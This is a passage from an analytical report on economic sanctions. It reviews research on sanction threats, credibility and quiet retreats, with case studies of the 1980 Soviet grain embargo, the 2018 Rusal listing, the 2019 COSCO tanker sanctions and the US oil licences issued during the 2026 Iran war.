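However, it concerns threats that the sender never carried out. Lifting a sanction after eight years may give a different impression, since the sender has at least shown that it will impose sanctions and bear their cost for a long time. A target may not know whether a waiver is a sign of weakness or routine administration.

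Researchers have also used the TIES data to compare three explanations of why sanctions threats work. The coercive explanation is that the target fears the economic damage. The informational explanation is that the target knows the sender well enough to be sure it is serious. The public-commitment explanation is that the sender's leaders would face audience costs, meaning a loss of support at home, if they backed down. To test these, the researchers measured how much damage news reports expected, how closely alliances connected the two countries, and how democratic the sender was.

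Expected damage mattered most. In disputes that ended before any sanction began, each step up a three-point scale of expected damage multiplied the odds of success by nearly six. Closer alliances and a more democratic sender made no significant difference to whether these threats worked, although they did make threats more successful relative to imposed sanctions. That pattern fits the idea that targets give in early when they believe the sender, but a country's level of democracy is a crude measure of what a leader would suffer for breaking a particular promise.

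Targets may not watch senders closely. Morgan and Kobayashi tested predictions from a formal bargaining model in which each government weighs the other side's costs and signals of resolve. According to Felbermayr and colleagues, they found virtually no evidence that governments in sanctions disputes paid attention to each other in this way. A government that overlooks such signals in its own dispute is unlikely to study the sender's record in other disputes closely.

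Scholars of military crises have argued for decades over whether backing down makes a state's later threats less credible. Some hold that leaders judge a threat by the power and interests at stake in the current crisis and largely ignore what the other side did in earlier ones. Others find that states that have backed down face more challenges afterwards. The first view is more plausible for sanctions if senders often give up when a new leader takes office, because a target can then attribute the retreat to that leader and draw no conclusion about the next one.

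The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that a sender gets the best terms when it cares least about its reputation. Targets worry about their reputations too. Those that expect further conflict fear that any concession will invite new demands, so a rival is likely to resist a demand that a friend would accept. A sender that keeps a costly sanction in place to impress other rivals may therefore get little from the rival it is punishing.

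None of this research examines firms or allies, which matter most for a denial control. A chip maker deals with the same licensing office for years and has a financial stake in predicting its next decision. It probably remembers past waivers better than a foreign ministry facing its first American threat. Even if later targets ignore a retreat, firms may respond to it by maintaining their business in the target country.

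### Sanctions that senders avoid

The earliest research on sanctions focused on famous cases such as Cuba. Felbermayr and colleagues point out that these cases were famous because they had lasted so long, which could happen only if the target refused to give in. From these cases, scholars concluded that sanctions do not work. Large data sets partly corrected this error by including short, obscure cases, and in one widely used set the governments imposing sanctions achieved their aims about 30 percent of the time. But even a complete list of sanctions leaves out those that governments considered and rejected because of the expected cost.

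In *The Imposition and Effectiveness of Sanctions*, Weber (2019) examined how trade with the United States affected the use of American sanctions from 1989 to 2015. His main models compare each of 160 countries with itself over time and control for coups, repression and the state of democracy. When a country's trade with the United States doubles, its chance of being under American sanctions in a given year falls by about 2 percentage points. Imports and exports each have this effect separately. Among countries already under sanctions, those that trade more with the United States face milder measures.

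Causation could partly run the other way, because sanctions reduce trade. Weber uses trade figures from the year before, but this doesn't remove the problem when a sanction has been in force for several years. The finding on severity has the same weakness. Still, governments are unlikely to ignore a cost that their own exporters describe to them in detail.

Weber then used each country's trade, wealth and conduct to predict how severe American sanctions against it would be, on a scale from 1 to 36. Russia and China account for 30 of the 65 country-years in which sanctions were much milder than predicted. The predicted severity for China in 2009 was about 19, which would mean at least targeted financial sanctions and aid cuts, but the only measure in force was an arms embargo.

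Weber attributes the gap to lobbying by American companies, and surveys of European firms help explain when companies lobby. These firms tend to ignore sanctions that cost them nothing and oppose those that hurt them. Companies therefore have more to gain from changing the details of a sanction than from fighting the decision to impose one, and a government can accept their changes while appearing to act. But Washington also had strategic reasons to treat Russia and China carefully, because both are nuclear powers with vetoes in the UN Security Council. Weber's statistics cannot show how much of the gap is due to lobbying.

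If governments avoid sanctions that would be costly to them, we can learn little from the sanctions they do impose about how they behave when costs are high. The few expensive sanctions in the data also come from unusually determined governments. Suppose one sanction would cost its sender 2 a year and another 10. A government that values its aim at 5 a year will impose only the first, and only governments that value their aim at more than 10 will impose the second. Those governments may keep their sanctions in place just as long as the others do. A researcher who compared the two groups might then conclude that market costs don't affect whether senders give up, even though a government that values its aim at 5 would have dropped its sanction if the cost had risen from 2 to 10 after it began.

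This makes it risky to read the findings on capitulation as proof that politics matters more than market costs. It also separates foreseeable costs, which a government can take into account before it acts, from unexpected ones. An unexpected rise in the oil price, or retaliation harsher than officials predicted, adds to the cost of a sanction the government chose under easier conditions. Measuring the effect of market costs on resolve would require tracking those costs from month to month while the sanction is in force.

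The available measures fall short of that. TIES has an estimate of the sender's expected cost for 875 of its 1,412 cases. Its coders took these estimates from news coverage around the time of the threat and rated them minor, major or severe. A cost that appeared years later, or that the press failed to foresee, would not affect the score.

Lists of imposed sanctions also leave out targets that gave in to a threat. Weber and Gerald Schneider found signs of the resulting distortion when they compared American and European sanctions. American threats succeed more often than European ones, but sanctions imposed by the EU succeed more often than those imposed by the US. They argue that targets take American threats more seriously because a US president can act alone, whereas the EU needs unanimity among members with different trade ties to the target. The targets that still refuse American demands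 are therefore the most stubborn. So a high failure rate among imposed American sanctions may partly reflect how credible the threats were.

### Retreats that leave no record

Senders can also weaken a sanction without ending it. IST was designed to capture some of this, and in its earlier version senders removed sanctions gradually in more than 43 percent of cases. Where several senders had sanctioned the same country, they all stopped in the same year less than a third of the time. A single end date would hide most of this easing.

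Unlike gradual removal, a decision not to enforce a sanction usually produces no official documents. The EU's arms embargo on China has formally been in place since 1989, but Attia and Grauvogel note that it has practically no effect on European arms sales there. UN sanctions on Libya were dormant for years before the Security Council formally lifted them in 2003. The share of sanctions still formally in force therefore overstates how many senders have held firm.

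Waivers and general licences are harder to count than repeals. A licence may allow a few shipments of medicine or most of a country's oil exports, and its legal form doesn't show which. Counting every licence would make planned humanitarian exemptions look like weakness, but leaving licences out would miss one of the easiest ways for governments to relieve market costs.

Reversals can also be temporary. The EU lifted sanctions on Fiji and Togo and later reimposed them on the same grounds. Researchers can count each case as one long sanction with a gap or as two short ones, and the choice affects the average sanction duration in their data.

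These limits matter most for denial controls. IAI, an Italian research institute, observes that sanctions have a poor record of coercing targets and a better, though less noticed, record of constraining them. Studies that classify endings as either compliance by the target or capitulation by the sender don't fit a control that never had a demand attached. If the sender drops the control because the technology is obsolete, the target has conceded nothing and the sender has not given in, yet the legal record can look the same as when the sender drops it because exporters want the sales.

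## When have rising prices or lost sales ended a sanction?

Data sets on how sanctions end do not track monthly market costs, but records of individual cases sometimes do. Good price records exist for three American measures: the limit on grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1980, and the blacklistings of the aluminium producer Rusal in 2018 and of a tanker subsidiary of China's state-owned shipping group COSCO in 2019. People remember all three because Washington gave way, so these cases can show how market costs influence officials, but not how often.

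### The grain embargo, January 1980 to April 1981

A five-year agreement required the Soviet Union to buy at least 6 million tons of American wheat and corn a year and let it buy up to 8 million without further talks. In October 1979 Washington agreed to sell it as much as 25 million tons over the next twelve months. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, and on 4 January 1980 President Jimmy Carter suspended shipments above 8 million tons, withholding 17 million. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Grain Embargo* (1981), the embargo was to continue indefinitely, or until the Soviets withdrew from Afghanistan or American policy makers rescinded it.

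Other exporters soon replaced much of the missing American grain. Canada, Australia and the European Economic Community promised not to replace it, but Argentina refused to join them. *The Partial Suspension of Grain Sales to the USSR* (Cochrane 1980), written nine months into the embargo, compares actual Soviet imports in the first half of 1980 with estimates of what they would have been without the embargo. American shipments were 3.1 million tons instead of 15.3 million, while shipments from everyone else were 11.5 million instead of 5.3 million, so the Soviet Union replaced about half of what it had lost. According to *Monitoring Difficult Shortfall Substantially Offset*, some American grain may also have reached the Soviet Union through northern European ports, because grain from different countries is interchangeable and hard to trace.

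Observers disagreed about how much the embargo hurt the Soviet Union. Cochrane found that Soviet meat production in the first eight months of 1980 was 4 percent lower than a year earlier. The Christian Science Monitor's *The grain embargo did pinch the Russians* reported that slaughter weights fell between 1978 and 1980, by 5 percent for cattle and 8 percent for hogs. But the Soviet Union also had a very poor harvest in 1979, and Zeimetz, in *Effects on the USSR of the 1980 U.S. Embargo on Agricultural Exports*, concluded that the embargo itself had little short-term effect on livestock.

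American officials expected grain prices to fall, so they closed the futures markets for two days. Corn in Chicago then dropped from $2.63 a bushel on 3 January to $2.30 on 10 January, or about 13 percent. It was back above its old price by 5 February and traded around $3.40 in late summer. Wheat in Kansas City fell from $4.40 before the embargo to $3.78 in April and recovered only in September, although Cochrane attributes the spring slump mainly to good weather and the prospect of a huge crop. J.B. Penn, who headed economic research at the US Department of Agriculture in 1980, recalled to Agri-Pulse that "prices just tanked", but corn's fall lasted only about a week.

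To limit the damage, the government had taken over exporters' cancelled contracts, bought grain from farmers and paid them more to keep grain in storage. These measures cost between $2.5 billion and $3 billion, though Cochrane expected the Treasury to recover at least half when farmers repaid their loans and the government sold its grain. The Agriculture Department's Economic Research Service later concluded in *Embargoes, Surplus Disposal, and U.S. Agriculture* (1986) that these policies had more than offset farmers' immediate losses.

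Farmers also complained that they had missed a boom. Many believed the suspended sales would have sent corn prices soaring, as in 1973. Cochrane thought they were partly right. But they were counting all 12 million tons of lost corn sales. World demand had fallen by only about 6 million tons, because buyers who lost Argentine or Canadian grain to the Soviets could buy American grain instead.

According to Cochrane, the embargo was well received at first in most of the country, but opinion in the Midwest turned against it in the spring. He attributes this partly to officials' confused handling of the support programmes. In August 1980 the National Governors Association debated and rejected a resolution calling for an end to the embargo. By then Ronald Reagan was campaigning for president on a promise to lift it. Carter extended it for another year on 2 January 1981, less than three weeks before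 he left office.

Reagan waited three months to end the embargo. In his statement of 24 April (Reagan Library, 1981), he explained that Moscow might have seen an immediate end as weakness, and argued that farmers "had been unfairly singled out to bear the burden of this ineffective national policy". That day, Reagan (1981) directed the Commerce Department to terminate the restrictions at once, although Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan and Moscow had conceded nothing. Secretary of State Alexander Haig had advised against the move, Gutman reported three weeks later in *Reagan’s grain decision still mystifies*, and the head of NATO criticised it publicly. Gutman saw no sign yet of the big Soviet orders that farmers had hoped for.

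Reagan said he ended the grain embargo for economic reasons, but grain prices don't explain the timing. Corn had been well above its pre-embargo price since the previous summer. The embargo ended when it did because Reagan had promised to end it and won the election. This fits the statistical finding that countries imposing sanctions tend to give them up after a change of leadership.

#### The laws that followed

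Farm groups then tried to make another embargo harder to impose. In 1981 Congress required the government to compensate farmers for certain agricultural embargoes, and in 1982 it protected existing export contracts. In 1985 it barred presidents from using the national-security powers in the main export-control law of the time to restrict farm exports.

The compensation rule, still in the U.S. Code, applies when the government restricts exports of a farm product to a country without restricting all exports there. The country must also have bought more than 3 percent of American exports of the product the year before. The government must then pay farmers the difference between the average market price over the next 60 days and the full "parity" price, a benchmark based on farmers' purchasing power in the early twentieth century. It owes the full difference even if the embargo caused only part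 of it. A grain-only embargo could therefore be very expensive for the Treasury, while a ban on all exports to the same country would trigger no payment.

The contract rule is weaker. Under the U.S. Code, a president may not block farm exports under contracts signed before the embargo was announced if delivery is due within 270 days, except during a declared war or national emergency. According to a legal memorandum in the House Committee on Agriculture's *Selective Agricultural Embargoes Act of 1999* (1999), presidents imposed most later embargoes under an emergency-powers law. That law requires a president to first declare a national emergency, which also triggers the exception to the contract rule.

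These laws are also commitment devices, but they commit the government not to impose a control. Their supporters worried that customers would stop relying on American grain. The committee complained that the United States had spent 19 years trying to undo the impression that it was an unreliable supplier of wheat. It is uncertain whether the embargo did that much damage. Zulauf, Coppess and colleagues (2018), in *U.S. Corn, Soybean, Wheat Exports and USSR Grain Embargo*, found that exports held up during the embargo years and fell afterwards. The Economic Research Service had blamed most of the later decline on a strong dollar and slow world growth. Zulauf and his colleagues doubted that this was the whole explanation, because wheat exports never again came near their 1981 peak, but they could not isolate the embargo's share. The embargo was also the fourth American restriction on farm exports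 in seven years.

### Rusal, April 2018 to January 2019

On 6 April 2018 OFAC blacklisted seven Russian oligarchs and twelve companies that they owned or controlled. They included Oleg Deripaska; his holding company, En+; Rusal, the aluminium producer that En+ controlled; and EuroSibEnergo, a power company. In a letter to Congress that December, the U.S. Treasury (2018) said it had imposed these sanctions in response to the Kremlin's conduct abroad, including its occupation of Crimea, its support for the Assad government in Syria and its cyberattacks. Rusal was the largest producer outside China and supplied about 6 percent of the world's aluminium.

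#### The market's reaction

Aluminium on the London Metal Exchange cost just under $2,000 a tonne before the listing. Within ten days, Reuters reported, it had risen almost 20 percent to $2,377.50. In the first full week, the price made its largest weekly gain since the exchange launched the contract in 1987. On 19 April, 13 days after the listing, it reached $2,718, about 37 percent above its level before the listing, according to Engineering News' *Sanctions fallout upends metals as aluminum, nickel burst higher*.

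Part of this jump came from speculators who had bet heavily on falling prices. Just before the listing, their positions equalled 22 percent of all open contracts. They then had to buy aluminium contracts to limit their losses, and by the following Thursday their positions had shrunk to under 4 percent. The London exchange also announced that it would stop accepting newly delivered Rusal metal from 17 April, so traders rushed to find other brands. Rusal was stockpiling its metal, so the supply still existed.

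The shortage of alumina was more serious. Refineries make alumina from bauxite ore, and smelters turn it into aluminium, so a smelter without alumina has to stop. Rusal's refinery at Aughinish in Ireland got bauxite from the mining company Rio Tinto and, as Argus Media reported, sent alumina to Rio Tinto's smelters in Iceland and France. Rio Tinto began declaring force majeure on some of its contracts, invoking a clause that excused it from deliveries events had made impossible. So did Glencore, the trading company that sold much of Rusal's metal. An Australian alumina price index rose 16.7 percent overnight to about $557 a tonne, its highest since the index began in 2010.

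The listing was one cause, and a Brazilian court's partial closure of the Alunorte refinery after allegations of toxic spills was another. The refinery normally made about a tenth of the alumina outside China, so the sanction hit a market that was already short, as in the bad years of the worked example. In its letter, the Treasury later acknowledged that Rusal subsidiaries in Ireland, Sweden, Jamaica, Guinea and elsewhere had faced "imminent closure" without relief.

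#### The licences

On 23 April, 17 days after the listing and four days after the price peak, OFAC extended the deadline for American customers to end their business with Rusal from 5 June to 23 October. According to Engineering News' *US extends deadline for Rusal sanctions, aluminium prices dive*, the Treasury also promised not to impose secondary sanctions, meaning it would not punish non-Americans for doing business with Rusal. It said it would consider lifting the sanctions if Deripaska gave up control. Aluminium prices fell more than 8 percent on the news. Rusal's shares rose nearly 18 percent in Moscow, and those of its American competitor Alcoa fell more than 13 percent.

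European leaders had pressed President Trump to ease the sanctions, and the French president was due in Washington that week. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin publicly cited "the impact on our partners and allies" as the reason for giving Rusal's customers more time while his department considered the company's petition to be removed from the sanctions list, according to Akin Gump's *OFAC Issues General License Expanding and Extending Authorized Activities with RUSAL* (2018). Greg Barker, a former British energy minister, led the companies' talks with OFAC.

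The talks took eight months, and OFAC kept moving the deadline. AL Circle's *U.S Treasury further extends wind-down period for Rusal to December 12* (2018) records an extension from 12 November to 12 December, which the Treasury said it granted because it was still reviewing the companies' proposals. Lester's *OFAC further extends EN+, RUSAL & EuroSibEnergo licences* (2019) reports that on 16 January OFAC extended a later deadline, 21 January, by a week. The first extension had given customers more than four extra months, but the later ones mostly lasted a few weeks, which kept some pressure on Rusal without cutting off its buyers.

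#### The deal and the vote in Congress

The Treasury announced on 19 December that it would lift the sanctions in 30 days. Deripaska would cut his stake in En+ from about 70 percent to 44.95 percent and could vote no more than 35 percent of the shares. Eight of the twelve En+ directors would be independent of him, and half the board would be American or British. Rusal's chairman would resign. The companies would send OFAC monthly certificates of compliance and their board minutes, and OFAC could put them back on the sanctions list if they broke the agreement. Deripaska stayed on it, and his dividends remained frozen.

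Deripaska received no cash for the shares he gave up. But one block went to VTB, a Russian state bank under partial American sanctions. VTB held those shares as security for his companies' debts, so he may still have benefited. Another block went to a charitable foundation, and several people with family or professional ties to him remained shareholders. En+ agreed to hand those people's votes to an independent party, and VTB was to do the same with the votes from its block. The deal therefore limited Deripaska's control more than it changed who owned the company.

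A 2017 law gave Congress 30 days to review the decision. To stop it, both chambers had to pass a resolution of disapproval, which the president could veto. On 16 January 2019 a motion to advance one failed in the Senate, where eleven Republicans joined the Democrats in a 57 to 42 vote but the motion needed 60. The House voted for disapproval the next day by 362 to 53, but the Senate had already blocked the resolution. OFAC removed the companies from the list on 27 January, as En+ Group (2019) announced.

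Market costs were also a factor in this vote. JD Supra (2018) noted that when the Treasury notified Congress, the review period was due to end three days before the licences expired. If Congress blocked the deal and OFAC did not renew the licences, lawmakers would share the blame for what happened to the aluminium market.

#### A retreat or a success?

The Treasury presented the result as a success for coercion, arguing in its letter that it had listed the companies because of Deripaska and that he no longer controlled them. The concessions were substantial, and he probably would not have accepted them without the threat. If the Treasury had wanted only to calm the market, it could have removed the companies from the list in April without asking for concessions.

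The order of events supports the other reading. OFAC relaxed the rules before Deripaska had given up any shares, when only the price of aluminium and the number of worried allies had changed. The Treasury set out its terms for removing Rusal from the list in the same announcement. It gave its fullest statement of what the listing was meant to achieve in December, when it had a deal to defend. The Russian policies that had prompted the action in April had not changed.

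The April licence is best described as a retreat, and the January removal as a bargain that the retreat affected. After April, Rusal had good reason to doubt that OFAC would ever let the licences expire, which probably weakened the Treasury's bargaining position. The Treasury still got much of what it asked for, perhaps because banks and customers would not fully trust a company that depended on short licences. Another Deripaska company, the vehicle maker GAZ, offers a rough comparison. It also received repeated licences but was not part of the December deal, which JD Supra took as a sign that GAZ's talks were going badly. However, GAZ mattered far less to world markets, so the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

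### COSCO's tankers, September 2019 to January 2020

On 25 September 2019 the U.S. government blacklisted two COSCO units based in the port of Dalian for carrying Iranian oil. One operated tankers and the other managed ships and crews. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said the United States would "sanction every violation of sanctionable activity". The sanctions were meant to cut Iran's oil exports, of which China was the only major buyer.

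The units had only about 40 tankers, but roughly two dozen were supertankers, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Lifts Sanctions on COSCO's VLCCs* (2020). Oil traders were also unsure whether the sanctions covered the parent group's fleet of more than 1,000 ships, and they rushed to hire replacements. Scheid (2020) reported that the price of sending a supertanker from the US Gulf Coast to China rose from $7.9 million on the day of the listing to a record $21 million on 14 October.

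Ten days after that peak, OFAC issued a general licence that let companies maintain or wind down their dealings with the tanker unit until 20 December. In late November it clarified that the licence also allowed new charters and fuel sales if they matched a company's earlier dealings with the unit, and it later extended the relief to 4 February. On 31 January 2020 OFAC took the tanker unit off the blacklist but left the ship-management unit on. An American official told Reuters that this preserved some leverage over China and COSCO (*US Lifts Sanctions on COSCO's Dalian Unit*, Maritime Professional, 2020).

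No one announced what COSCO had promised in return, if anything. The Treasury referred questions to the State Department, which at first declined to comment. *Global Sanctions Team Persuades US Government to Remove Sanctions*, by COSCO's lawyers at Latham &amp; Watkins, calls the removal a success but mentions no terms. China imported about half as much Iranian oil in 2019 as in 2018, but that figure covers the whole year, and American sanctions on Iranian oil had begun long before the COSCO listing.

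Freight rates explain the licence better than they explain the removal, because by 30 January the same voyage cost $8 million, almost what it had cost on the day of the listing. The trade talks between Washington and Beijing are a better explanation for the removal. A source familiar with the Chinese position said a senior Chinese official had raised COSCO's case in the talks, and the two governments signed their "Phase One" agreement about two weeks before the removal. The expiry of the licence on 4 February may have added some urgency, because it could have set off another scramble for ships.

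### How quickly officials responded

| Case | First relief | End of the measure | What the target had conceded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet grain | 4 days (aid to farmers; embargo unchanged) | 476 days | Nothing |
| Rusal | 17 days | 296 days | Deripaska's majority stake and control |
| COSCO tanker unit | 29 days | 128 days | Nothing made public |

In the two blacklisting cases, a price spike led to temporary licences within a month, but the sanction itself ended later and also for another reason, an ownership deal in one case and probably a trade agreement in the other. In the grain case, the other reason was an election. Prices therefore seem more likely to lead to exceptions than to end sanctions outright.

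The type of loss affected the kind of relief. The grain embargo left American farmers with unsold crops, and the Agriculture Department already had programmes it could use to pay them, so Carter could protect farmers and keep the embargo. No such programme existed for an Irish refinery or a trader who needed a supertanker. Compensating them would have meant paying foreign companies on three continents, whereas a licence cost the Treasury nothing. Washington also used licences for Russian oil in 2026.

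The organisation of the government may explain why COSCO's customers waited longer for relief than Rusal's. Slow information does not, because officials could follow both aluminium prices and freight rates daily. Analysts told Reuters that political appointees at the State Department had pushed for the COSCO sanctions and left OFAC to deal with the effect on markets. The Treasury had made the Rusal decision itself, and allied governments whose factories were threatened knew whom to contact.

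The effect of the relief on prices also differed. Aluminium fell as soon as the Treasury announced the extension, while freight rates had already started to fall before OFAC issued its licence, as charterers adjusted and worked out which ships they could use. Some of the disruption after a new sanction is confusion that clears up without any concession, and a government that grants relief when prices peak can't know how much. The 2018 episode gave buyers a reason to wait, since a manufacturer that held out until the Treasury relented paid less for aluminium than one that rushed to replace Rusal's metal in the second week.

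## What happened to oil sanctions in the 2026 Iran war?

The 2026 war made American sanctions on Russian and Iranian oil, already years old, far more expensive to enforce. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil. Brent crude, the main international benchmark, rose to nearly $120 a barrel in March, a price last seen in 2022, according to The Kyiv Independent's *US renews Russian oil sanctions waiver for 1 month* (2026). This was a bad year like those in the worked example, except that the sender, the United States, had helped cause it.

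OFAC then issued a series of general licences, at first only for oil that was already on tankers.

| Issued (2026) | Oil covered | Set to expire | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | Russian, loaded by 5 March, for Indian buyers | 3 April | A wider licence overtook it within days |
| 12 March | Russian, loaded by 12 March | 11 April | Lapsed for six days |
| 20 March | Iranian, loaded by 20 March | 19 April | Lapsed |
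| 17 April | Russian, loaded by 17 April | 16 May | Lapsed for two days |
| 18 May | Russian, loaded by 17 April | 17 June | Lapsed |
| 22 June | Iranian, including new production | 21 August | OFAC revoked it on 7 July |
| 9 October | Russian diesel, including new production | 7 April 2027 | Still in force in early December |

### Russian oil at sea, March to June

The first licence let Indian refiners buy Russian cargoes that sanctions had left stranded. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it "deliberately short-term", according to The Whistler's *U.S. Approves Sale Of Russian Oil To India* (2026). On 12 March OFAC extended the permission to buyers in other countries. The Kyiv Independent's *US temporarily eases Russian oil sanctions as Iran war drives price surge* (2026) reports that Bessent defended the measure as narrow, short and limited to oil already in transit. He added that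 Russia would gain little because it earns most of its energy revenue from taxes on extraction. A few days earlier, Energy Secretary Chris Wright had said policy towards Russia had not changed.

The Russian licence expired on 11 April. At a White House briefing on 15 April, Bessent said that the administration would renew neither that licence nor the Iranian one, which had four days left. He explained that buyers had already used the Russian oil that was at sea in early March. Two days later OFAC issued a new Russian licence, valid until 16 May.

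A jump in oil prices can't explain the change of mind. Brent was at about $96 when Bessent spoke, according to Rigzone's *Bessent Says USA Won't Renew Iranian, Russian Oil Waivers*, and fell below $90 on the day of the renewal, after Iran's foreign minister declared the strait open. According to Bloomberg's *US Allows Russia Oil Sales Waiver To Expire Despite Tight Market* (2026), Bessent later told senators that more than ten of the poorest and most energy-dependent countries had asked for an extension. His account is plausible, since several Asian governments had been lobbying for one. But American petrol prices had also risen, and AFP's *U.S. Extends Sanctions Waiver on Purchases of Russian Oil* (2026) noted that congressional elections were due in November.

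Much the same thing happened in May. Bessent said there were no plans to renew the licence, and it lapsed on 16 May, as Pakhnyuk (2026) reported in *US waiver permitting Russian oil purchases expires without renewal*. The next day he announced another 30 days of relief for "the most vulnerable nations", and OFAC issued a new licence on the Monday, according to gCaptain's *U.S. Extends Russian Oil Waiver Through June as Oil Markets Tighten* (2026).

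The third lapse, on 17 June, came after the United States and Iran had agreed to reopen the strait. The day before, President Trump said that Washington had lifted the sanctions so as not to "impede the oil" and could soon restore them because oil was flowing again. The Moscow Times reported in *White House Allows Russian Oil Sanctions Waiver to Expire for Third Time* (2026) that the price of Urals, Russia's main export crude, had by then dropped from a wartime peak of around $120 to under $65. Trump's explanation leaves little doubt that these licences were reversals made for economic reasons.

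### Iranian oil: price relief, then a bargain

The March licence for Iranian oil had the same purpose as the Russian one, even though the United States was at war with Iran. OFAC let it expire on 19 April. American forces had begun to blockade Iran that month, and they disabled several tankers they accused of breaking the sanctions.

OFAC issued the June licence to carry out a promise in an interim peace agreement. Bessent said that in return Iran had committed to free transit through the strait and to readmitting international nuclear inspectors (Schuler, 2026, *Trump Treasury Issues Sweeping Iran Oil Waiver*). The terms were much more generous than in March. Iran could now sell newly produced oil and take payment in US dollars (Holland & Knight, 2026, *U.S. Authorizes Sale Of Iranian Oil For 60 Days*). Iran had not been able to sell its oil openly since 2018, and buyers would now find it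 harder to demand a discount for the risk of breaking American law, according to ABC News (2026, *What to know about Treasury Department's temporary license for Iranian oil sales*).

Brent was near $77 on the day OFAC published this licence (World Oil, *U.S. eases Iran oil sanctions under temporary peace agreement*, 2026). The administration had refused to help Iran sell oil in April, when Brent was almost $20 higher and the need for cheaper oil was greater. The June licence is therefore better described as a concession in peace talks than as a measure taken only to lower oil prices. The two aims aren't entirely separate, because the open strait that Iran offered was worth more to the world's oil buyers than the licence itself.

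American officials had called the relief "performance-based" and said they could withdraw it at any time, according to JNS's *US reimposes oil sanctions on Iran*. They withdrew the 60-day licence on 7 July, about two weeks into its term, after attacks on three tankers in two days. OFAC banned new purchases immediately and gave companies ten days to finish existing business, as Schuler reported in *U.S. Revokes Iran Oil Waiver After Hormuz Attacks, Launches New Military Strikes* (2026).

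Many buyers had never used the US waiver. On 30 June Bessent said Iran had found no customers besides China because others feared the consequences, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Bessent Says Iran Oil Sales Still Limited Despite US Waiver* (2026). They had good reason to be cautious, since European and British sanctions still applied and the US could revoke the waiver. On 29 June The National Law Review's *OFAC’s General License X and the Easing of Iran Energy Sanctions* (2026) advised companies to write contracts that allowed for early revocation, and the US revoked the waiver eight days later.

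Washington then went beyond restoring the old restrictions. On 24 August, as part of a campaign called Operation Economic Outcast, OFAC suspended several older exemptions, which Mr. Sanctions' *August 24, 2026* (2026) lists. In November the Treasury said that Iran had loaded no oil onto ships since the campaign began, according to JNS's *US sanctions Iranian oil traders, regime insiders selling dwindling reserves*. Bessent claimed on 2 December that the campaign had halted Iran's oil trade. Both claims about the campaign's effects come from the department running it, but there is little doubt that the department was willing to tighten sanctions on Iran while fuel was expensive.

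### The diesel deal

By autumn the main shortage was diesel. Ukrainian drones had damaged so many Russian refineries that Moscow stopped exporting diesel in July, and the war with Iran had cut supplies from the Middle East. American drivers paid $3.75 a gallon before the Iran war and $6.16 in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump’s Plan to Import Russian Diesel Stalls on the High Seas*.

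Trump had meanwhile signed the Graham Act of 18 September to punish Russia more severely. The law provided for tariffs of up to 500 percent on Russian goods. It also provided for tariffs of up to 100 percent on the largest buyers of Russian oil and gas if they kept buying, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *Trump Administration Waives Graham Act Sanctions And Tariffs Targeting Russia* (2026) explains. On 9 October, Trump announced that President Vladimir Putin had agreed to supply diesel to the United States and other countries. On 16 October, he waived the law's Russian sanctions and tariffs, two days before they were due to take effect. The law allowed him to do this whenever he judged it to be in the national interest, according to Legal 500's *OFAC Update* (2026).

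OFAC's *General License No. 135* (2026) had none of the limits that Bessent had stressed in March. It ran for 180 days instead of 30, covered diesel that Russia had not yet produced and allowed imports into the United States. Reuters' *Exclusive-First Russian diesel from Putin-Trump deal heading for US, data shows* (2026) described the deal as part of an effort to lower prices before the 3 November elections. Other motives may have mattered too. Wright said the administration wanted to encourage Moscow to end the war in Ukraine, while Axios reported that Trump acted because President Volodymyr Zelensky had refused to stop attacking refineries, according to Babel's *FT*.

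Congress had banned imports of Russian oil in a separate 2022 law, and Congressman Lloyd Doggett (2026), whose name is on that law, said the deal violated it. The administration insisted that the licence was legal. Raufoglu reported in *Amid Legal Uncertainty, US Lawmakers Warn Banks, Ports Over Russian Diesel Imports* that lawmakers from both parties warned banks, ports and fuel companies to stay away from the deal and raised the prospect of investigations. The governor of New Jersey gave port operators a similar warning. Oil lobbyists said that companies became even more nervous after the Democrats did well in the elections.

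No Russian diesel reached the United States. Several tankers changed course for Brazil or the Mediterranean, and the last one, which had been drifting off the American coast since 9 November, left around 1 December. A lawyer quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *Trump's diesel deal with Moscow falters* said that an OFAC licence could not override the restrictions Congress had imposed. Although the president could waive the Graham Act, he could not make port operators ignore the 2022 ban. The legal doubt was enough to deter importers, even without a court ruling.

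Hungary's continued purchases of Russian crude are separate from this sequence. OFAC allowed them under an exemption for oil that arrives through the Druzhba pipeline and extended that exemption to March 2027, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *U.S. Treasury extends sanctions waiver for Hungary's MOL to import Russian crude* (2026).

### Did the licences make fuel cheaper?

Crude prices followed news about the strait much more closely than they followed the licences. By mid-May, Russian cargoes had been legal to buy for all but six days of the previous two months. Oil still cost around $100 a barrel and American petrol about $4.50 a gallon, as Lawder and Gardner reported in *US Treasury allows sanctions waiver on Russian seaborne oil to lapse*. Prices fell sharply only when Washington and Tehran reached an agreement. Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Elizabeth Warren argued in May that there was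 no evidence of lower fuel costs for Americans. The price record is consistent with their claim, although prices might have been even higher without the licences.

A licence lowers the world price only if it brings oil to market that would otherwise have stayed unsold. If it sends a cargo to India instead of China, the Indian refiner is better off, but world supply doesn't change. In June, Bessent told a House committee that Russian oil "was always going to China" and could now go to American allies, according to Space War's *Treasury chief says US may issue country-specific sanction waivers for oil*. He was answering the charge that the licences had enriched Russia, but if he was right, they mainly redirected oil and can't have lowered prices much.

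The stronger argument for the licences is that they helped countries that could not get enough oil. An importer running out of fuel may care more about getting a particular tanker than about a few dollars on the price. But a general licence helped every eligible buyer, including countries that were less vulnerable. India was hardly one of the world's most vulnerable countries, and its purchases of Russian crude were near record levels in April and May. Bessent seems to have accepted this problem with general licences by June, when he said that any further waivers would probably be for named countries.

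Diesel supply, at least, did increase. Russian exports rose from 135,000 barrels a day in September to 271,000 in October, according to Meduza's *Trump’s diesel deal with Putin helped Russia double its exports* (2026). Ukraine had paused its attacks on refineries at about the same time, so the deal does not account for all of the increase. The increase was also small, about 3 percent of US consumption alone. Croucher (2026), in *Putin’s tiny diesel armada sailed past Russia’s big customer*, calculated that the first promised instalment would have met American demand for thirteen and a half hours.

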